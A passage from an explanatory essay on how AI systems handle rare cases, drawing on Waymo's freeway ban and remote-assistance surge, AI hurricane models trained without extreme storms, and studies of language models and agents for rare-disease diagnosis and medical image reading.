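A hospital has only a handful of misses of any one rare kind, and its staff may never learn about some of them. Rare situations are also a problem for driverless cars and storm forecasts, but failures there are much easier to count. Somebody usually notices a crash at once, and forecasters learn within days whether a hurricane forecast was right.

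### Limits, safe stops and remote staff

Waymo runs driverless taxis. Its safeguards correspond roughly to eligibility rules, abstention and referral in a medical system.

Waymo decides in advance where its cars may drive, including on which types of road. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had allowed them on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas. If a car meets something it cannot handle, it must stop safely on its own, because there is no driver to take over. It can also send a question to remote staff, such as whether the road ahead is closed. They look at the car's camera images and answer or suggest a path, but the car still steers and brakes itself.

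One remote worker can help many cars in turn, which costs less than having somebody behind the wheel on every trip, as in Wentworth's example. But stopping is not always safe. A car that stops in a freeway lane can cause a crash, and one that stops in a narrow street can block a fire engine.

*Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) argues that driverless cars took so long to arrive because driving requires matching humans in the worst case, while benchmarks measure average performance. The US has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions. By comparison, the best models at the time misread about one handwritten digit in 1,000.

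Commenters objected that very few of those decisions are matters of life and death. Drivers can correct most mistakes a moment later, and they slow down when they see something puzzling ahead. Waymo's safeguards work similarly, in that the car does not have to identify everything on the road if it can detect in time that it should stop or request help.

### What 271 million miles can show

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove they were safe. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the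 cars were 20% better would take far longer.

| What the cars must show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

Waymo has since driven enough miles to answer the question about injuries. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of 271 million driverless miles. The analysis found 841 fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

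An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours Waymo, but by a smaller margin. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) also suggests a weaker result in Austin, which a pooled average would hide.

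Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three fatal accidents in 271 million miles. Showing that the cars are no worse than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one. Waymo's cars have already been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles. Including or excluding a crash like that, which the Waymo car did not cause, makes a large difference when only about three are expected.

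### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated incidents in work zones and a video of a car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city, the second such halt that year. By the end of November, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

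Waymo said that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed its injury figures. A car can have an excellent average record and still be dangerous in certain situations. Roadworks are common, but each site has its own arrangement of cones, signs and workers, so the sites together resemble the many unusual kinds of scan in the imaginary screening service.

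The safeguards also failed at the first step, which is detecting the problem. If a car classifies a closed lane as open, its safeguards won't trigger a stop or a call for help, just as medical software won't refer a scan for a dark bleed it hasn't flagged as unusual.

The regulator restricted the cars before there were enough injuries to prove a statistical difference. Three cars had visibly made the same mistake in the same place, which suggested a shared fault. California still allowed the cars on city streets, where most of the evidence in their favour came from. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Restricting where the cars can drive is like narrowing a medical tool's intended use.

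### When many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some asked remote staff for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that replies came late, and stalled cars blocked junctions until the company suspended its service. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

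Each request was sensible on its own. But one cause affected the whole fleet, so the usual number of requests was a poor guide to how many staff the company would need.

Referrals in medicine can surge for the same reason. The imaginary screening service expects 5,750 referrals a year, or about 16 a day. If a scanner upgrade caused the detector to flag every image as unfamiliar, clinicians would receive all 274 of that day's scans. A screening service could postpone most of those readings. An emergency department could not, so the department would need a plan for calling in extra radiologists.

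### A weather model that had never seen a strong storm

Storm forecasting is a cleaner test of how a network handles a kind of case it has never seen. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms from the training data of FourCastNet. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the world's weather six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further ahead.

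The training data were snapshots of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2015. Forecasters grade hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers made five versions of the training data and trained five networks on each. They then tested all 25 networks on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Snapshots removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
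|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random 25%, none with a storm of Category 3 or above | About the same |
| All with a tropical storm of roughly Category 3 or above (25%) | Far too weak |
| Those with such storms in the western Pacific | In between, for storms in that ocean |
| Those with such storms in the North Atlantic | In between, for storms in that ocean |

The random removal shows that the failure did not come from having less data. The networks trained without strong tropical storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals, while the Category 5 storms fell below 970. Given a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken, and their forecasts gave no sign that anything was wrong.

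Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because these networks did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms and even the paths of strong storms. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The networks could transfer some knowledge from one ocean to another. Those trained without strong western Pacific storms had seen strong storms elsewhere, and on 3 of the 13 western Pacific test storms they did about as well as the networks trained on everything. Mid-latitude storms did not help, even though some had equally low pressure, because they draw their energy from a different process. A rare case may therefore be easier to handle if the network has seen others with the same underlying mechanism, rather than cases that are only similar in one measurement.

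Sun and colleagues tested only one model, which took less computing power to train than newer ones. They expect other models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way. Reweighting cannot help with events that are missing from the training data, so they see more promise in adding storms from physics-based simulations. Medicine rarely has an equivalent, since nobody can calculate from first principles how an undescribed disease would look on a scan.

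### DeepMind's hurricane model

Google DeepMind's hurricane model shows how much a model can gain from records of rare events when they exist. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained it on decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. The cyclone records took up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the weather data. The weather data divide the world into squares up to about 28 kilometres wide, which blur a storm's strongest winds. The experts' cyclone records supplied the missing wind speeds, much as a radiologist might label findings that a report left out.

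For storms in 2023 and 2024, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based system. It also improved forecasts of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within a day. Researchers score these forecasts by dividing the number of correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. The score rose from just under 0.3 to 0.5, which still means one false alarm or miss for every correct warning.

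The model can also produce 1,000 possible futures for a storm instead of the usual 50. If an outcome has a 1 in 500 chance, a set of 50 has about a 10% chance of including it, while a set of 1,000 has about an 86% chance.

The model did well again in 2026. Through 6 September, its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model correctly placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana.

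None of this contradicts the experiment by Sun and colleagues, because DeepMind did not withhold the strongest storms from training. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) counts three Category 5 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific that year. Even the most intense, Polo, did not exceed the historical record, since its pressure was the second-lowest recorded there, behind Patricia's in 2015.

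*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested another DeepMind model, which located about 90% of 41 storms from 2025 more accurately than the European physics-based system but still tended to underestimate their peak winds. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports that the older approach still does better when the weather breaks records.

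### How far the comparison goes

| | Driverless car | Hurricane model | Software that clears patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to doubt | Stops or asks remote staff | Gives a wide range of outcomes | Refers the patient |
| Human check before the output takes effect | Usually none | A forecaster | None |
| When an error comes to light | Usually at once | Within days | Months or years later, if ever |
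| Next chance to correct it | A moment later | The next forecast, hours later | The next test, or the patient's return |

The hurricane model's success is evidence for using AI to assist specialists. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) quotes Dan Brown, who heads operations at the National Hurricane Center, as saying that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Specialists decide which models to trust for a particular storm and blend those models' forecasts, using live satellite and aircraft data.

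Blending helps most when the models make different mistakes. Alet and colleagues found that adding DeepMind's model to the center's usual blend cut track errors by 28% on average, partly because its errors differed from those of the physics-based models. For the same reason, a second algorithm in a hospital should come from a different developer.

Waymo is the closer match for autonomous medical AI, but a car has advantages that medical software lacks. It can brake if its first judgement was wrong, and a crash leaves evidence that people can trace to the car. When medical software clears a patient, the patient goes home, and the software can't correct a mistake unless someone arranges another test.

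Hospitals also cannot collect evidence about rare cases as quickly as self-driving companies can. Waymo could open freeways in a few cities and close them within days of an incident. A hospital that gradually extended its software to new groups of patients would have to keep second reads until it had follow-up results, which could take years.

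## Whether general-purpose models do better on rare cases

Hospitals cannot collect rare cases quickly, but a general-purpose model may already have been trained on descriptions of them in textbooks and case reports. A hospital could replace its narrow system with such a model, or keep the narrow system and use the general-purpose model only for cases the narrow system refers. The evidence so far favours the second option. General-purpose models can help a great deal once a doctor suspects a rare disease. Researchers know much less about how well these models pick out unusual patients among ordinary ones, and the models still make serious mistakes when interpreting images.

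### Diagnosis from written records

*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* describes DeepRare, which uses a language model to direct more than 40 specialised tools. DeepRare accepts a doctor's notes, a list of symptoms or genetic test results. According to The Next Web's *How an AI system beat experienced doctors at diagnosing rare diseases*, it forms possible diagnoses, checks them against the patient's details, searches the medical literature and analyses genetic variants. It then revises its list and ranks the remaining diagnoses.

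In one test, DeepRare and five rare-disease physicians, each with at least ten years' experience, diagnosed the same 163 cases. All worked from symptoms recorded in standard codes, and the physicians could use search engines but not AI. Global Genes reports that DeepRare's first answer was right in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the physicians, a difference of about 16 cases. The right disease was among the top five answers in 78.5% of cases for DeepRare and 65.6% for the physicians.

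Coded symptoms probably put the physicians at a disadvantage, since they normally read full notes and can examine the patient. Such input can also limit DeepRare's performance. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepRare with the team's own model, RaDaR, on patient records from three Chinese hospitals. RaDaR read the full text and beat DeepRare by 21 to 35 percentage points.

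| Hospital | RaDaR, full records | RaDaR, coded symptoms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

RaDaR lost its lead at two of the three hospitals when it had only the coded symptoms, so most of the gap seems to come from details the codes leave out.

DeepRare's developers also report 95.4% expert agreement with its reasoning. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that this figure measures the accuracy of its references, which ten specialists checked in 180 cases. A diagnosis can be wrong even if every reference is accurate. More than 600 medical institutions have registered to use DeepRare, but BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) notes that its clinical impact remains unproven.

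### How much the tools contribute

Without tools, language models have often done worse than older software built specifically to diagnose rare diseases. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* tested seven language models on 5,213 published cases. The best model ranked the correct disease first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the specialized tool Exomiser.

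*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes liteOdyssey, a system that gives a general-purpose model a set of medical databases and a written diagnostic procedure. Clinicians helped refine the procedure by reviewing the system's mistakes on 50 cases. To measure how much each part helped, the researchers tested GPT-5.4 on 150 cases of recently described or poorly catalogued diseases, adding the parts one at a time.

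| What GPT-5.4 had | Right disease ranked first |
|---|---|
| The patient's symptoms only | 6.0% |
| Better instructions | 4.7% |
| Better instructions and databases | 30.7% |
| Databases and the full procedure | 60.7% |

The model could recall few of these diseases unaided, but it could often find them if it searched the right sources and weighed the results properly. This is an advantage over a narrow image classifier, which cannot look anything up. However, tests on published cases may overstate the system's performance, because the databases it searches draw on the same medical literature.

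### The hardest patients

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is an American programme for patients whom ordinary medical care has failed to diagnose. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (2025) tested two models on 90 patients the network had eventually diagnosed, after a median search of 7.6 years. ChatGPT-4o listed the right diagnosis among its possibilities for 12 patients (13.3%), and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so for 9 (10.0%). The historical rate for clinicians' review was 5.6% (5 patients). The models worked from the summary written when each patient entered the programme, according to VUMC's *AI tools could shorten ‘diagnostic odyssey’ for patients with rare diseases* (2025).

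Newer models do better, but not by as much as the published cases suggest. Nguyen and colleagues ran liteOdyssey with GPT-5.3 on 515 of the network's patients. It ranked the right disease first for 20.4% of them, compared with 16.7% for the same model without the tools and procedure. On 1,243 published cases, liteOdyssey with GPT-5.4 had scored 59.3%.

Models score even higher on tidy descriptions. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues wrote one short description for each of 40 rare diseases, based on symptoms in a national registry. Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 of the 40. A hospital that relied on this result could expect 90% accuracy, but get closer to 20% on its most puzzling patients. Some of those patients have unusual symptoms, and others may not have had the decisive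 test when their summary was written.

### New leads in unsolved cases

A general-purpose model can also re-examine old cases as medical knowledge grows. In a study published in NEJM AI, researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave the o3 Deep Research model 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve, most involving children. For each case, the model received coded symptoms and a filtered table of genetic variants, and proposed an explanation with supporting evidence. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports that the model's leads produced 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases.

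At least two team members reviewed each lead, using the standard criteria for judging genetic variants. A lead counted as a diagnosis only if the variant met those criteria, a certified laboratory confirmed it and the clinical team gave the result to the family. Someone else had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the team's records did not include them. The other 11, about 3% of the cases, were new.

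The study did not measure how much work false leads caused. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), Alan Beggs, one of the researchers, says the model usually suggested two to six possibilities per case, and that sometimes none was right. Across 376 cases, that would be roughly 750 to 2,250 suggestions, or between 42 and 125 for every diagnosis. That rate is acceptable for families who have waited years for an answer, because experts check every suggestion before anyone acts on it, but it would be unacceptable in a system that worked alone.

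One of the 18 diagnoses shows how broad knowledge can help. A child with early psychosis also had heart, immune and developmental problems, and the data for part of chromosome 22 were of poor quality. The model suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing, although the variant table listed no such deletion. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion. A narrow program that only ranked the listed variants could not have suggested it. The case supports the argument against narrow systems that some rare cases need knowledge from outside the task.

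### Doctors working with the models

RaDaR's developers built it by training a general-purpose model on about 154,000 rare-disease cases. About two-thirds of these were synthetic, written by other language models from databases of known symptoms. In a test with a smaller model, adding synthetic cases raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on the diseases with the fewest real examples. This method suits text better than images, because a database can list the symptoms of a disease without showing how it looks on a scan.

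RaDaR is one of the few such models tested in a randomised trial. Chen and colleagues assigned 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals to diagnose five rare-disease cases each, using either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR. Seventy-six of the physicians finished.

| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct diagnoses without any help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
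| Correct diagnoses with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Share of wrong diagnoses made with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |
| Confident wrong diagnoses, as a share of all cases | About 20% | About 33% |

RaDaR raised the physicians' accuracy by 21 percentage points without slowing them down, but their confident errors rose from about one case in five to one in three. A doctor who is confidently wrong may start the wrong treatment instead of ordering another test or asking a colleague, as an unsure doctor probably would. The analysis of confidence was exploratory, and the physicians were not treating real patients, so the trial does not show whether RaDaR would help or harm patients overall.

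Doctors can also reject good advice. In the orthopaedic study, senior physicians correctly diagnosed 59% of the cases alone and 83% after seeing a model's answers. The model had scored 90%, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. Part of their improvement may have come from seeing the same cases twice in one day.

### Reading images

All of these results depend on someone first describing the patient's condition in words. A screening system has to start from the image, and general-purpose models are much less reliable at interpreting images.

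*CaseScope* (November 2026), a benchmark of pathology images, asked models to name the disease without a list of options. Four proprietary models named it exactly in 30.3–60.6% of cases, and 28 open models did so in 2.1–30.0%. The proprietary models also misjudged the disease's behaviour, such as whether a growth was benign or malignant, in 14.2–26.1% of cases. In a multiple-choice version, the researchers presented each case ten times with the options in a different order. No open model gave the same diagnosis all ten times in more than 22% of cases. A hospital could use this method to decide when a model should abstain, by repeating the question and referring the case if the answer changes.

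In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven leading systems in October on 32 real cases, most of which remain unpublished. Each case included medical images and a feature known to mislead anyone who relies on familiar patterns. The researchers conclude that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding". Radiologists make this mistake too, but it is especially worrying in a model meant to catch what a narrow system overlooks. If the narrow system is looking for a lung nodule, for example, the general-purpose model needs to notice the broken rib. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the test does not show how often the models would fail on ordinary ones.

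Comparisons with radiologists can also mislead. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026) reports a test that involved judging whether a particular finding was present in each of 80 chest X-rays.

| Reader | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B, a small medical model | 100% |
| Image-only system | 93.8% |
| Text-only system that never saw the X-rays | 83.8% |
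| Three radiologists, majority answer | 76.3% |
| Three radiologists, individually | 58.8–81.3% |

The finding was present in every X-ray, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The researchers included the text-only system to expose this kind of problem. Its lead over the radiologists could be due to chance, but it did so well without the images that a high score doesn't prove a model can read an X-ray. A fair test also needs normal X-rays and a check on whether the model's answers get worse without the image.

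### Patients nobody suspects

The text-based studies have a similar weakness, because nearly all their patients had a rare disease or were strongly suspected of having one. A model could suggest rare diseases for every patient in these studies without lowering its score, but in a screening service almost all of those suggestions would be wrong.

Chen and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by running RaDaR on the records of 113 patients after each hospital visit. It listed up to ten diseases each time, and for 61% of patients the list included the right one before doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. On average, this could have saved 1.9 months. But all 113 patients turned out to have a rare disease, so the study does not show how many healthy patients, or patients with common illnesses, would have received an equally alarming list.

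If one patient in 1,000 had an undiagnosed rare disease, a model that flagged 80% of such patients and 5% of everyone else would raise about 62 false alarms for each patient it found. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of language-model agents designed for the harder task of searching a hospital's entire record system for patients who may need genetic sequencing. To judge such a system, a hospital needs to know how many false alarms it raises as well as how many patients it finds.

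### Guessing

General-purpose models can give an answer when the correct response is "I don't know." OpenAI warns that language models can produce plausible explanations that fail on closer inspection.

Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets half of the rest wrong, and declines to answer the others. A second model answers only 60 correctly but gets a tenth of the rest wrong and declines the others. The first gives 15 wrong answers and the second gives four, so the best model for referrals may not be the one with the most correct answers. A hospital should measure how often a model guesses on medical cases, including some that nobody could solve from the information given.

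A model's stated confidence is not a sufficient safeguard. Jiang and colleagues found that it remained far too high for ultra-rare diseases. But in the NEJM AI study, in cases the team had already solved, confidence averaged about 86 out of 100 for consistently correct answers and 42 for the others. The researchers used it to decide which leads to examine first, but not to decide which were true.

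### A general model behind a narrow one

These strengths and weaknesses suggest a way to divide the work. The narrow system reads every scan and clears the routine ones within its intended use. It refers the rest to a clinician, who records a first judgement before seeing any AI answer, to limit automation bias. A general-purpose model then reads the scan, the patient's history and earlier results, and suggests possible diagnoses and tests that could tell them apart. The clinician makes the final decision.

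Parts of this design already exist. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes AT-CXR, an agent that decides when to read a chest X-ray automatically and when to defer to a radiologist.

In the imaginary screening service, the detector refers 800 of the 1,000 unusual scans. The table assumes, as before, that the detector's flags are independent of the system's errors and that clinicians misjudge 10% of the unusual scans they receive. It also assumes that the general model halves the clinicians' errors, which no study has shown for images.

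| Arrangement | Errors on the 800 referred scans | Errors on the 200 other unusual scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow system alone | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Clinicians judge the referrals | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| General model helps the clinicians | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| General model also checks cleared scans and catches half the errors | 40 | 30 | 70 |

A general model that sees only referrals cannot correct the 60 errors on scans that were never referred. It could catch some of them if it also checked the cleared scans, but if it raised a false alarm on 5% of the ordinary ones, clinicians would have about 4,700 more scans to read each year, on top of the original 5,750. It may also miss what the narrow system missed if it stops at the first finding.

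Before using this design, a hospital should run both systems on the same stream of ordinary and unusual scans without showing clinicians the results. That would show how many false alarms the general model raises and whether the two systems miss the same cases. If both miss old, dark bleeds, the second system adds little protection for its cost.

The next step would be a randomised trial in which clinicians judge referred scans with or without the general model. The trial should count confident errors as well as accuracy, given what happened with RaDaR. It would need about 430 unusual scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in clinicians' error rate from 10% to 5%. The imaginary service refers 800 a year, so the trial could finish in about 13 months. It could not show whether the model helps with any particular one of the 200 unusual kinds, since clinicians would see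 only about four referrals of each in a year.

The model's developer would probably release a replacement before such a trial ended. The NEJM AI study tested o3, and OpenAI points out that the results do not cover its newer models. A hospital would therefore need a contract that keeps the tested version available, and would have to repeat at least the silent trial before switching to another.
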